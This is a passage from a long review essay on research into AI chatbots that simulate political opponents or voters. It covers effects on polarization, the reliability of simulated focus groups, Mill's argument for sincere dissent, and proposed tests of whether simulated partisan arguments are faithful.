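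Partisans have a lot to learn about each other. Lira Luttges and colleagues review research showing that people exaggerate the other party's positions, misjudge who belongs to it, and overestimate how hostile its members are toward them. People also expect hearing opposing views to be more unpleasant than it is. Someone with all these beliefs will avoid the conversations that could correct them.

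### Conversations between real partisans

Even when real opponents talk, the topic seems to matter. In *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization*, Santoro and Broockman (2022) paired Democrats with Republicans for video calls. In their first experiment, 478 people talked for about 12 minutes about what a perfect day would be like. The researchers told only some of them that their partner supported the other party. Afterwards, those who were told rated the other party's voters about 9 points warmer on the 100-point feeling thermometer than those who weren't. Three months later the difference had disappeared.

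The second experiment, with 338 people, added two political topics: what participants liked about their own party and what they disliked about the other one. The perfect-day conversations increased warmth again, but neither political topic had a detectable effect. People who had explained the merits of their own party also felt less listened to.

Other political conversations may still be useful. Santoro and Broockman chose party preferences as the topic because it was the only one on which partners were sure to disagree. Ordinary Democrats and Republicans often find that they agree on specific issues. The participants were also unusually willing to talk, since only 478 of the 7,756 people who completed the screening survey ended up in a conversation, though some of the others dropped out because of scheduling or technical problems.

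### Five studies of synthetic contact

Lira Luttges and colleagues use "synthetic contact" to mean a conversation with a chatbot that represents the opposing party. They tested it in five preregistered studies with 3,960 American partisans.

| Study | Participants | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | 608, both parties | A live human opponent | People would accept 5.1 minutes of an unpleasant task to avoid the bot and 9.7 to avoid the human |
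| Misperception | 500, both parties | None (the same people before and after) | More accurate beliefs, and 4.3 points more warmth |
| Controls | 679 Democrats | A chat about cats and dogs, or a video game | Warmth of 29.2, against 17.0 and 17.1 |
| Choice | 1,069, both parties | A chat about cats and dogs | 67% chose to talk to a real opponent, against 61% |
| Duration | 1,104 Democrats | A chat about cats and dogs | 9.8 points more warmth at once, 1.0 a week later |

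In the avoidance study, participants chose repeatedly between a three-minute conversation about immigration with a member of the other party and an unpleasant task, writing about their own death for some number of minutes. Software adjusted the number of minutes after each choice until the two options seemed equally bad. Their choices had real consequences, because participants had to do whatever they picked last.

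On average, people would go to almost twice as much trouble to avoid a human as to avoid a bot. But the medians were 3.4 minutes for the human and 3.0 for the bot, so the typical participant hardly cared which they faced. The averages differ so much because a minority would go to great lengths to avoid a real opponent. Bots may be most useful for these people, who are also the least likely to join a dialogue programme.

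In the misperception study, people talked for ten minutes about environmental policy with a GPT-4o bot that had only the short prompt described earlier. About half of them felt warmer toward the out-party afterwards, and most of the rest didn't change. Without a control group, it's hard to know how much of this was due to the conversation. People who rate the out-party before and after chatting with a pleasant bot from that party can easily guess what result the researchers hope to see.

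The next study dealt with part of this problem by randomly assigning Democrats to chat with a Republican bot, chat with a bot that argued about cats and dogs, or play Space Invaders. Those who chatted with the Republican bot were 12 points warmer toward Republicans than the other two groups, which hardly differed from each other, so chatting with a friendly bot was not enough to produce this effect.

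One weakness is that the researchers excluded people who switched browser tabs too often or took too long. This left 198 people in the Republican bot's group and 244 and 237 in the others. If the groups started out equal in size, the Republican bot's group lost about 53 people, perhaps including those who liked Republicans least. But even if all 53 had rated Republicans at 0, the group's average would have been about 23, still well above 17.

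The choice study is the most relevant to whether simulated opponents can lead people to real ones instead of replacing them. After five minutes with an out-party bot or the cats-and-dogs bot, participants chose between talking to a real opponent for three minutes and writing about death for three minutes. The out-party bot raised the share who chose the opponent to 67%, from 61% with the cats-and-dogs bot. The increase was clear among Republicans and uncertain among Democrats, though the difference between the parties could be due to chance. Because the alternative was so grim, neither percentage shows how many people would talk to an opponent in everyday life. The study also measured only the decision, not whether the conversation that followed went well.

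In the last study, the warmth faded quickly. When 924 of the 1,104 Democrats returned after a week, the effect was no longer distinguishable from zero in the planned analysis. Lira Luttges and colleagues then combined these results with a follow-up of the earlier study of Democrats and found a small remaining effect of 0.12 standard deviations, mostly among the more extreme half. They had not planned this combined analysis, so it needs repeating.

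Both randomised studies that measured warmth included only Democrats, so the only evidence that a Democratic bot makes Republicans feel warmer comes from the study without a control group.

### When an inaccurate portrait helps

The misperception study also measured the real group, the simulation and the listeners' beliefs on the same scale, which is rare. Participants rated six statements about their habits as consumers, such as "I would describe myself as environmentally responsible", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), then guessed how a typical member of the out-party would answer. Lira Luttges and colleagues gave each bot the same statements and calculated its position as the average of the numbers 1 to 5, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each.

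| | Real average | Bot's position | Out-party's average guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 3.73 | 3.08 | 2.16 |
| Democrats | 4.15 | 4.58 | 3.96 |

Both bots were more extreme than the people they represented. The Republican bot's agreement with the statements was too low by 0.61 standard deviations, a substantial exaggeration, but Democrats' guesses were too low by 1.49. Democrats thought the average Republican disagreed with the statements, when the average Republican mildly agreed. A Democrat who believed the bot would therefore have had a much more accurate view of Republicans, though still a wrong one.

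This suggests a rule: an inaccurate portrait can still inform if its error is smaller than the listener's. Suppose the truth is t, the listener believes b, the portrait shows p, and the listener moves a share w of the way from b to p. The new belief is

(1 − w)b + wp,

and its error is at most

(1 − w)|b − t| + w|p − t|.

If |p − t| is smaller than |b − t|, moving any part of the way to the bot's position reduces the listener's error. For example, a Democrat who starts at 2.16 and moves halfway to the bot's 3.08 ends up at 2.62, and the error falls from 1.57 points to 1.11.

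Republicans became more accurate about Democrats after talking with the Democratic bot, which seems to contradict the rule. Their average guess had been off by only 0.24 standard deviations, while the bot was off by 0.56, so the conversation should have made them less accurate.

Averaging the guesses can cancel out individual errors, however. If one Republican guesses 3.45 and another guesses 4.85, their average is right at 4.15, although each is wrong by 0.70. The statistical models that Lira Luttges and colleagues report imply that individual Republicans were wrong by an average of 0.70 points before the conversation and 0.54 after it. The bot was wrong by 0.43, so it was more accurate than the typical Republican's own guess but less accurate than the average of all their guesses.

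The errors also ran in opposite directions, which helps. Republicans' average guess (3.96) was too low and the bot's figure (4.58) was too high, so a listener who starts at 3.96 and moves toward 4.58 gets closer to the truth at first. Moving a quarter of the way brings the listener to about 4.12, almost exactly the true value. The rule guarantees an improvement when the portrait is closer to the truth than the listener is, but a less accurate portrait can also help if it errs in the opposite direction and the listener doesn't trust it too much.

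These explanations describe how Republicans could have learned from the bot, but they don't show that Republicans did. Accuracy improved more in conversations whose content was closer to the six statements among Democrats, but not among Republicans. Republicans may instead have improved because they thought harder when they answered the questions a second time. A control group would have revealed this.

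The Democrats improved much more, with their average error falling from 1.68 points to 1.05, but that may not all be learning either. The Ideological Turing Test results suggested that people sometimes give unflattering answers about the other party to express dislike. If some Democrats did this before the conversation, becoming friendlier would have raised their guesses even if they had learned nothing from the bot.

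The rule also applies to each question separately. The six statements concern personal habits, while the conversations were about environmental policy. A Republican can hate waste and still oppose most environmental regulation, so a Democrat could leave with a more accurate idea of Republicans' personal habits but a less accurate idea of how they vote. The same bot that informs most Democrats may mislead one who grew up among Republicans and already had a good idea of their views, and listeners cannot tell from the conversation whether they are being informed or misled.

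The bots may also have come across differently in conversation than in their ratings. The Republican bot's ratings were closer to the stereotype than real Republicans' were, but when the researchers classified every message in the misperception study, surprisingly only 1.5% confirmed a stereotype of the party the bot represented. One bot in the controls study wanted to protect the environment while balancing this with jobs, and favoured clean energy "without going overboard with regulations". People who talked to the Republican bot may therefore have heard a more moderate Republican than the one the researchers scored at 3.08.

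### An opponent who agrees

A bot can also be unrepresentative by design. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, wanted to separate the effect of someone's party from the effect of their opinion, which is hard with real people because the two usually go together. They had 1,983 American partisans choose an issue and write down their view. Each then had a short conversation with a GPT-4.1 bot that spoke as a member of their own party or the other, and either agreed or disagreed with them.

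The agreeing opponent reduced polarization the most. Participants who talked to it had a thermometer gap 5.3 points smaller than those who talked to an agreeing member of their own party, mostly because they felt warmer toward the out-party. They also saw the parties as 9.6 points closer together on the issue, on a 100-point scale. A disagreeing member of their own party reduced the gap by 3.1 points, but mainly by making people feel cooler toward their own side. None of the bots made people's opinions noticeably more or less extreme.

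A simulated opponent who disagreed with participants, as most people expect an opponent to do, reduced the gap by 3.0 points. But the effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant among participants who realised the bot disagreed with them. People who noticed the disagreement may differ from those who missed it, so the comparison is imperfect, and Kim and colleagues interpret the result cautiously.

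All these figures are comparisons with people who talked to a bot simulating an agreeing member of their own party. The experiment had no group without a political conversation, so part of each difference could come from that bot making people more partisan. At least four weeks later, 1,627 participants answered the questions again, and nearly all the differences had disappeared. The clearest exception was that people who had talked to a simulated disagreeing member of their own party still saw their party as further from their own view.

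The agreeing opponent could have informed people or misled them, depending on what real opponents think. Before the conversation, participants placed members of the out-party about 55 points away from their own position on the issue. Talking to the agreeing opponent reduced this distance by about 11 points compared with the baseline group. That would make their beliefs more accurate if the real distance was, for example, 40 points, but would worsen an underestimate if it was 60. Kim and colleagues did not compare perceived distance with the real distance on the issues people had chosen.

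The bot agreed because its prompt told it to, so it would have supported a Democrat's view on abortion as readily as a view on road repairs. Its agreement was therefore no evidence of how many Republicans agree. Such a bot makes beliefs more accurate only when the listener has exaggerated the disagreement, and it would give the same reassurance to a listener who hasn't. In the synthetic contact studies, by contrast, the bots' positions came from the model and could at least vary with what Republicans or Democrats tend to say.

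On average, participants rated the agreeing opponent below the midpoint of the scale for how accurately it represented its party. Their estimates of the party still changed, so doubting a simulation's accuracy doesn't fully protect people from its influence.

A simulated opponent with atypical views can teach the listener something true if the listener knows the views are atypical. Many people believe the other party is more uniform than it is, though the survey evidence on mixed views showed that dissenters are common. A pro-choice Republican introduced only as "a Republican" leaves the listener to guess how many others share that view. If the bot instead said "About three in ten Republicans share my view on this", with a figure from a real poll, it would correct the belief that the party is uniform without suggesting that the whole party agrees with the bot.

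### Arguing for or against one's own view

In these studies, participants mostly asked questions or defended an opinion. In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) tested whether it is better to argue for one's own view or against it, as students do in some classroom debates. They had 469 Americans argue with a GPT-5.1 bot and another 58 write essays without one. The bot played an outspoken acquaintance with a strong opinion on an issue such as postal voting, and it always took the side opposite the one assigned to the participant. Participants who argued against their own view therefore heard the bot defend it.

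At first, arguing for one's own view narrowed the gap between how people rated those who agreed with them and those who disagreed by 0.21 standard deviations more than arguing against it did. It also moved their opinions further toward the other side. Zhu and colleagues had predicted the opposite, and the result seems to conflict with the earlier experiment in which arguing the opposite side reduced animosity. One explanation is that hearing a good case for the other side matters more than making one, and that people stop trying to persuade themselves when a fluent chatbot is defending their real opinion. Another is that 17% of those told to argue against their own view failed to do so.

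After two weeks, people who had argued for their own view no longer felt warmer toward their opponents. But the second session used a new issue, so they may still have felt warmer toward their opponents on the first one. People who had argued against their own view reported taking other people's perspectives slightly more readily than they had two weeks earlier. Zhu and colleagues had not planned this comparison and present it as an idea for further research. Only 58 people wrote essays, so the experiment can't show convincingly that using a bot is better than writing alone.

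### The effect of the bots' good manners

The bots in most of these studies were polite, patient and willing to see the other side, and real opponents are not always like that. If the bots' courtesy produced the results, the studies would show how people respond to courteous opponents, which is less useful than knowing how they respond to typical ones.

Manners can affect how people feel about those who disagree with them. In *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, Hruschka and Appel ran two experiments with 1,035 Americans. A GPT-4o-mini bot argued against each person's most extreme opinion on guns, energy, the federal deficit or the war in Ukraine. A receptive version hedged its claims, acknowledged the person's points and asked questions, while an unreceptive version argued bluntly. A control group instead chatted with a bot about firefighters.

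Both versions of the bot made people's opinions less extreme than in the control group, by almost exactly the same amount, but their effects on feelings were very different. People who had talked to the receptive bot felt warmer toward humans who disagreed with them than people who had talked to the unreceptive bot (d = 0.55), and they were more willing to talk to such a person (d = 0.29). The receptive bot also increased warmth compared with the control group, but by less (d = 0.23), so part of the difference between the bots arose because the unreceptive one reduced warmth.

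The AI's arguments seem to have changed participants' opinions, while its manner changed how they felt about people, even though it had no party and they knew it was an AI. Hruschka and Appel did not include human conversation partners, so their experiments can't show whether a receptive person would have had a stronger or weaker effect.

This makes the warmth in the synthetic contact studies hard to interpret. Lira Luttges and colleagues argue that information mattered more than friendliness, because the out-party bots differed from the cats-and-dogs bot mainly in how often they contradicted stereotypes. In the controls study, a model that scored the conversations rated the Republican bot about as friendly as the cats-and-dogs bot and slightly less empathic, so general pleasantness can't explain the 12-point difference.

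But courtesy can itself contradict a stereotype. A Democrat who expects Republicans to be hostile learns something from a polite Republican bot that they wouldn't learn from a polite bot with opinions about cats. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare polite and rude bots with the same party and positions.

The scoring doesn't settle the question either. Its instructions gave a conversation the lowest score for contradicting stereotypes if the bot represented no social group, as in every conversation about cats and dogs, so a large difference was partly built into the measure. In the two later studies, which used the longer prompt, the out-party bots also scored higher than the control bot on friendliness and empathy.

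Heide-Jørgensen, Eady and Rasmussen (2025), in *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate*, came closer to the necessary comparison by varying tone and party separately. In 2023, they had 3,303 people in the United States and Britain write about the political issue that mattered most to them. GPT-4 then wrote a counterargument in the style of a social media post. The post was respectful or disrespectful, used evidence or emotion, and was or wasn't open to compromise. It was also written as if by a supporter of the person's own party, a supporter of the other party or someone with no stated party.

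A respectful tone increased the share of high-quality replies by 9 percentage points. These replies gave a clear reason or showed willingness to compromise, and avoided disrespect and partisan attacks. Giving evidence added 6 points, and showing openness to compromise added 5. Replies were of similar overall quality whether the writer belonged to the person's own party or the other one, although writers labelled as members of the other party attracted more partisan attacks.

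However, a respectful tone did not reduce affective polarization, whereas the receptive manner in Hruschka and Appel's experiments did. One message may be too little, since Hruschka and Appel's participants had to send the bot at least six. The questions also differed. Heide-Jørgensen and colleagues asked about feelings toward the two parties, while Hruschka and Appel asked about feelings toward people who disagree on a particular issue, and a conversation about that issue could change those feelings more easily. None of the variations, including the respectful tone, changed people's positions on the issue.

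Readers also considered disrespectful writers more ideologically extreme, even though the researchers had varied tone independently of the rest of the argument. A simulated Republican could therefore seem more moderate than a real one because it was more polite, even if its positions were accurate.

How much more polite the bots are than real opponents depends on where people meet. In the avoidance study, some participants had a text conversation about immigration with a real opponent, and none of these conversations contained insults or swearing. In one, a Republican agreed with a Democrat that immigrating legally is harder than people think. The Republican added that this view was unpopular among other Republicans and gave that as a reason for not fully identifying as one. The Democrat replied with similar doubts about the Democratic Party. The bots' readiness to concede might therefore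 be fairly realistic for two strangers paid to talk for three minutes, but it would be a poor guide to an argument on social media or with an angry relative.

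## Simulated opponents in place of real ones in campaigns and deliberation

People who chat with a simulated opponent can still talk to a real one, but a campaign or newsroom that tests its messages on simulated voters may skip real voters altogether, leaving the simulation's mistakes uncorrected. Feroz and Kunst (2026), in *Can AI Debias the News?*, measured how large such mistakes can be. They had a language model rewrite liberal headlines to make them more acceptable to Republicans, tested the results on real Republicans, and repeated the test on simulated ones.

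### A news experiment repeated on simulated Republicans

The ten headlines came from the opinion pages of MSNBC, a liberal American news channel, and were the ones a separate group of conservatives had trusted least. OpenAI's o3-mini replaced emotive words with milder ones, changing an "attack" on the Civil Rights Act to a "criticism", for example. 176 Republicans read all ten headlines, each shown at random in its original or softened version. They rated each headline from 1 to 7 on three questions, and later rated its bias against conservatives from 0 to 6.

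Next, o3-mini simulated 176 Republicans. Each had a real participant's age, gender, race, trust in the media, mental flexibility, attachment to conservatives and familiarity with each topic, and read the same versions as that participant. The table gives the effect of softening a headline, in points on the scale.

| | Real Republicans | Simulated Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Bias against conservatives | −0.09 | −0.44 |
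| Trustworthiness | +0.05 | +0.27 |
| Telling the whole story | −0.01 | +0.25 |
| Openness to the article's perspective | +0.04 | +0.29 |

All the simulated effects were distinguishable from zero, but none of the effects on real Republicans was. The simulation overestimated the benefit by 0.22 to 0.35 points on a seven-point scale. That error is small, but an editor who relied on the simulation would have adopted a technique that doesn't work. A larger human sample would probably not have confirmed the predictions, because all four lie outside the 95% confidence intervals for the real effects.

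Another 100 real Republicans saw both versions of each headline side by side, although ordinary readers see only one. These raters judged the softened versions 3.7 points less biased on a 100-point scale. That is equivalent to about 0.22 points on the scale in the table, or half the simulated effect.

Familiarity with a headline's topic also affected the simulated Republicans' trust much less than it affected real participants' trust. Real participants trusted a headline much more if they had recently seen its topic in the news, with each standard deviation of familiarity adding 0.87 points of trust. For the simulated participants it added only 0.03, although the prompt stated how familiar each person was with the topic.

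In a second experiment, Feroz and Kunst let o3-mini change how a headline presented the issue. For example, the claim that Trump's order is a license to discriminate became a report that the order is "viewed as permitting discrimination". The reframing worked on a new sample of 176 Republicans, and the simulation predicted the right direction on all four measures. It still exaggerated the drop in perceived bias, which was 0.38 points for real Republicans and 0.96 for simulated ones. The simulated change in trust was 0.50 points, much closer to the real change of 0.41.

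The simulation was less useful for predicting who would respond. Feroz and Kunst repeated the test with five more OpenAI models, and all six predicted that the new headlines would gain the most trust among people who identify strongly with their political side. Among real people, the strength of identification made no difference. Real people who distrusted the media responded most, whereas o3-mini's simulated Republicans gained more trust in the headlines if they already trusted the media. Three of the models also wrongly predicted that liberals would dislike the new headlines.

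GPT-5, the newest of the six models, made the largest overestimates on three of the four measures in the second experiment. All six came from one company, and current models may do better. But overestimation is also common outside this study. Feroz and Kunst cite a replication of 156 psychology experiments in which GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects but generally overestimated their size.

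A simulation can have this flaw and still rank options correctly. On every measure, o3-mini correctly predicted a larger effect for the reframed headlines than for the softened ones. An editor could have used it to choose between the two techniques, but not to decide whether softening was worth doing.

### Simulated focus groups in the 2026 campaigns

Campaigns often need to choose between drafts of a message, so even a rough ranking is attractive. In April, Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reported that Republican strategists were using AI to simulate voters' attitudes to events such as the Iran war, while many Democratic operatives were wary of the privacy risks. The simulations' influence on the midterm campaigns is unclear. Schneier on Security's *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* (2025) warned that the most important uses of AI in the 2026 elections might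 not come to light until 2027 or later.

The case for simulated voters rests mainly on speed and cost. Organising a human focus group can take weeks. In *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters* (2026), published in the trade magazine Campaigns & Elections, Allen Porter imagines a campaign manager asking a model what undecided voters think on the morning after a debate and getting an answer within minutes. Harvard's Ash Center says a campaign can also ask simulated constituents about things nobody has discussed online, follow up on their answers, and generate data about groups too small to poll. The evidence on minority positions casts doubt on the last benefit, because rare combinations of views are among the first things a simulation loses.

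Even companies that build simulated voters recommend them for modest purposes. Ipsos' *Marginal Moments*, which describes the AI personas the polling company used during Britain's 2024 election, recommends them mainly for early creative work. One of its results supports this caution. After reading statements from local candidates, four out of five personas preferred a candidate from a party they had not previously favoured. Real voters would be very unlikely to switch in such numbers after reading such statements. The personas probably overreacted to new text in the prompt, as the simulated respondents of Bang and colleagues did when they read news stories.

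Porter thinks the main danger is that simulated voters sound plausible, since campaigns would ignore them if their answers were absurd. He cites an early test in which GPT-3.5 simulated respondents to the American National Election Studies. When researchers used the simulated answers to estimate relationships between traits and opinions, 48% of the relationships differed significantly from those in the human data, and nearly a third of these ran in the opposite direction. GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, but newer models have not removed the problem. Verasight found that simulated voters still predicted the 2026 Senate races less accurately than polls did.

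Human focus groups have weaknesses too. They usually have six to ten members, often people with free time or an interest in the fee, and one or two may dominate the discussion. In Karpas (2026), *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies campaign technology at Syracuse University, worries that AI, unlike a human group, could make the public's idea of itself partly artificial. This would happen if politicians, who influence what the public thinks about, learned what the public thinks from AI and repeated it back.

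Simulated opponents could make this worse by misleading even people who never use them. Suppose a simulation portrays Republicans as angrier than they are, and a Republican campaign writes its advertisements for these angry voters. Democrats who see the advertisements will reasonably conclude that Republicans are angry.

### Conditions for using simulated groups

*Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for when a party may rely on simulated focus groups, based mainly on what the group is for. If a party wants to learn how voters make sense of politics by talking to one another, the rules always require real people, however low the stakes. Simulated participants are too agreeable, drift away from their assigned views and leave out minorities. In one experiment the paper cites, simulated focus groups kept repeating the same opinions and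 soon stopped producing new ideas.

Simulation is more acceptable for narrower tasks, such as comparing drafts or checking how a message might fare after a scandal. The requirements for these tasks are stricter when a wrong answer could do more harm.

| Stakes | Example | Minimum requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Internal brainstorming | Personas written in a prompt |
| Moderate | Reversible decisions about schedules or resources | Simulated voters based on real data, preferably corrected with help from real people |
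| High | Paid advertising or targeting | Simulated voters corrected with help from real people, and only to decide what to test next |

At the highest level, a party would also need evidence from real focus groups or experiments before using a message. In an interview with Karpas, Novelli says a decision such as entering an alliance with another party should not depend on a simulated group.

These rules fit the results of the headline experiments fairly well. Someone following them could have used simulated Republicans to rank the two techniques, but would have needed real ones before adopting either. However, Novelli and colleagues have not tested whether parties that follow the rules make better decisions. Their main illustration explains the procedure but is not evidence that it works, because the campaign it describes is invented. In that campaign, real voters respond to a message with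 doubts that the simulation missed.

Factions within a party also have reasons to misuse simulations. Novelli and colleagues warn of "results shopping", in which a faction repeats simulations until one supports its preferred policy. Repeated runs are expensive with human groups but almost free with simulated ones. A favorable result could also be easy to find, since the estimates of Shor and colleagues varied between runs even when the facts in the prompts stayed the same. One safeguard would be to make staff record every run, including those with results they disliked.

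A subtler risk is that staff who rarely listen to voters will forget how to tell polite agreement from enthusiasm, a skill they cannot relearn in the middle of an election. Novelli and colleagues concede that this argument has less force for parties with no tradition of research with voters. For a small party that could never afford human focus groups, cheap simulations might be a net gain.

Novelli and colleagues would ban some uses outright, including simulating another party's voters to design attacks, discouraging targeted groups from voting, and using simulated groups to refine disinformation. The ban on designing attacks would be hard to enforce, because a Democratic campaign might simulate Republicans to find out what they care about, and the same transcript would reveal which attacks might hurt. Novelli and colleagues acknowledge that the bans would not be self-enforcing and offer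 them as a standard for holding parties to account.

### Mill's argument for sincere opponents

The philosopher John Stuart Mill gave the best-known argument for hearing real opponents in chapter 2 of *On Liberty* (1859). He held that people who know only their own side of a question know little even about that side. If they can't answer the opposing reasons, or don't know what those reasons are, they have no grounds for preferring their own opinion.

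Mill thought people should hear opposing arguments from "persons who actually believe them; who defend them in earnest" and who make the strongest case they can. He did not think it was enough to learn these arguments from one's own teachers, who put them in their own words and attach a refutation. People who learn them only that way, he argued, never feel the full force of the difficulty their own view has to overcome.

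This argument has two requirements, and a model might meet one better than the other. First, the case must be as strong as possible. GPT-4 did reasonably well at this when Hackenburg and colleagues had it write partisan messages, some of which persuaded readers better than those of professional consultants. Second, the speaker must believe the case. This matters partly because believers know which reasons convince them, and an argument can be persuasive even if no believer would give it.

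In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001), the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues tested whether a dissenter's sincerity makes a difference. People discussed a problem in a group where one member argued against the majority, either sincerely or as a devil's advocate whom the others knew to be playing an assigned role. Those who faced a sincere dissenter produced more solutions, and more original ones. The result held for several versions of the devil's advocate role, which differed in what the group knew about the advocate's real opinion.

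*Improving decision making by means of dissent*, from the same year, found a possible side effect of using a devil's advocate. People who heard one tended to think of more arguments for the view they already held. They may have felt that they had considered the other side and so could keep their opinion.

### What a simulated opponent lacks

A chatbot that a user has told to argue like a Republican resembles the devil's advocate, since the user knows its role is assigned. Its arguments might therefore provoke less fresh thinking than the same arguments from a real Republican. But Nemeth's experiments involved groups of people, and a private conversation with a bot may work differently. The synthetic contact studies found that people could feel warmer toward the out-party after talking to a bot, so an opponent doesn't have to be sincere to affect people, although feeling warmer is different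 from thinking harder about a question.

Someone who sincerely disagrees with everyone else in the room also risks being disliked, and their willingness to take that risk gives the others a reason to think the objection matters. A model takes no such risk, and it would argue the other side just as readily if the user asked.

Real opponents may also be surprised by a new argument and change their minds, find a new reply or take offence, and the speaker learns something from their reaction. Simulated opponents react too, but their reactions are less informative. The simulated Republicans in the headline experiment responded to changes of wording that did not affect real ones, and the simulated debaters in the study by Taubenfeld and colleagues drifted toward the model's own views. A real opponent can surprise the speaker too, perhaps by describing a recent experience that nobody has written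 down.

A third difference is that real opponents have standing to correct claims about their views. Suppose a committee of Democrats is drafting the handgun licensing law from the earlier example, and one member says that opponents only care about the Second Amendment. A real opponent in the room could reply that this is not why she opposes licences. The committee would have to take her seriously because she is an authority on her own reasons and will have to live under the law. A model can generate the same reply, but the committee has no particular reason to believe it. If the model simulates Republicans inaccurately, its output may well support the misstatement instead.

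Better training could make a model's reactions more realistic, which would reduce the problem with surprise, but it would not make the model sincere or give it the right to speak for anyone.

### When the alternative is no opponent

Defenders of simulated opponents can reply that the alternative is often to have no opponent to talk to. The committee may be working late at night, or in a city where it knows no Republicans. Santoro and Broockman found when recruiting for their video calls that even people invited to talk to an opponent seldom do.

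Mill would have had some sympathy with this reply. He thought that if an important truth had no opponents, people should imagine them and supply the strongest arguments a skilful devil's advocate could devise. He also hoped teachers would find a substitute for real controversy that would make students feel a question's difficulties as if a "dissentient champion, eager for his conversion" were pressing them. A chatbot could be such a substitute. But Mill was describing cases in which real opponents had disappeared, and the United States still has many Republicans and Democrats.

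A poor substitute can also be worse than none. With a simulation, an editor in the headline experiment would have believed that the softened headlines worked, instead of knowing that nobody had tested them. The reply is therefore strongest when people use a simulated opponent to find objections they had missed, because they can judge those objections on their merits. It is weaker when they use one to predict how real opponents will react, because they cannot check the prediction without asking those opponents.

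An AI agent could also join a group of real people. Novelli and colleagues suggest that it could defend a minority view that nobody in a focus group holds, and a citizens' assembly could use one in the same way. They consider it unacceptable in nearly all cases to hide that the agent is an AI, so the other participants would have to be told. They might then discount what it says or speak less openly. If Nemeth's results carry over, a participant known to be artificial would stimulate less original thinking than a sincere one.

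### Models compared with deliberative polls

In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing materials. The participants discuss the issues in small groups, question experts with opposing views, and then answer the survey again. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method in the 1980s to find out what the public would think if it had the time and information to consider an issue properly.

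In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) used such polls to judge how language models influence people. They argue that people who disagree about a policy might still agree that deliberation is a fair way to change minds. If talking to a model shifts opinions in the same direction as deliberation does, that is some reason to consider the model's influence benign.

The study used 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023, on taxes, benefits, energy, voting and AI chatbots. In it, 4,088 Americans each chatted with one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three-quarters discussed one of the poll topics for about ten minutes, and the rest talked about travel. The models acted as discussion partners and did not play members of either party.

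For each proposal, Hewitt and colleagues compared the average change in opinion after these conversations with the change in the original poll. The two were positively related, both for the political topics and for those about chatbots. This relationship did not appear among people who had discussed travel, so using a chatbot does not alone explain the result. The six models influenced people in similar ways.

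On a scale from 0 to 10, the average distance between Democrats and Republicans fell by 0.31 points in the deliberative polls. After the conversations with models, it rose by 0.03 points, which is indistinguishable from no change. Hewitt and colleagues had not planned this comparison. They suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear more often than human opponents would, but did not test this.

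Another possible explanation is that the conversations contained no opponents. In a deliberative poll, a Democrat may sit at a table with Republicans and have to answer them. In this experiment, Democrats and Republicans talked to a model separately, so they could learn the same facts without hearing how the other side weighs them. However, the polls also provided briefing materials and experts, so the missing opponents may not be the reason. A better test would have some participants talk to a neutral model and others to a simulated member of the other party.

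The choice of topics also makes it hard to apply the results to the fiercest disagreements. Half of the twelve topics were about chatbots, on which the parties have no long-established positions. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed since the last suitable poll, but it is one of the subjects where people might most want to understand the other party.

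## Measuring whether a simulated argument is faithful

A model that matches party members' survey answers may not have recovered their reasons, as Wu and Bodhwani (2026) point out in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*. They reviewed 70 works on making models represent human disagreement, published up to October 2026. None met their criteria for measuring how well a model covers the range of views within one country or demographic group.

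A test of whether simulated arguments are faithful could have three parts. In a recognition test, real adherents of a political view try to tell simulated arguments from real ones. In an endorsement test, they rate whether a text states their reasons and whether they would want it to represent them. A coverage test compares the model's reasons with a list collected from adherents. This combined design is a proposal. Researchers have tried each method, often on other kinds of text, but apparently nobody has applied all three to the same simulated partisans.

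### Recognition by adherents

To test a simulated Republican, researchers would show Republicans two arguments for the same position, one by a real Republican and one by the model, and ask them to pick the real one. If the simulation is perfect, they will be right half the time.

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, used this side-by-side format to test whether programs could pass as human. Participants exchanged messages with a person and a program for five minutes, then chose which was the person. They chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in 73% of rounds when its prompt told it to play an introverted young person who uses slang. They chose Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 56% of rounds when it was given the same prompt.

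The 73% result shows that a simulation can be distinguishable from real people because it is too convincing. If Republicans picked the simulated Republican as the real one that often, the simulation would fit their idea of a Republican better than real Republicans do, which might be a sign of stereotyping. A test of fidelity should therefore also count it as a failure when judges' accuracy is far below 50%.

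The model's score should also be compared with that of human impostors, such as Democrats writing as Republicans. If judges can tell real Republicans from the model about as often as from the Democrats, the model imitates Republicans about as well as an ordinary opponent does. This may be a low bar, since both parties passed the human Ideological Turing Test. A second comparison, with a deliberately poor simulation, checks that the judges can recognize a bad imitation. Jones and Bergen used ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, which participants mistook for the human in 23% of rounds. If they had chosen ELIZA half the time, they would have done no better than chance against even a poor chatbot, and the other results would have meant little.

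Judges who know the subject well can make the test harder to pass. For *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on Daniel Dennett's works, then asked him and the model the same ten questions. Experts on Dennett picked his answer out of five 51% of the time, compared with 20% by chance, but on two questions they chose one of the model's answers more often than his. The researchers matched the answers for length and did not select the model's best attempts, and a political test should do the same.

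### What 54% correct can establish

Suppose Republicans pick the real argument in 216 of 400 independent judgments, or 54%. The standard error is

√(0.54 × 0.46 / 400) ≈ 0.025,

which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 49% to 59%. The interval includes 50%, so the result is not significantly different from guessing. But it also includes 59%, so it can't establish that the arguments are indistinguishable.

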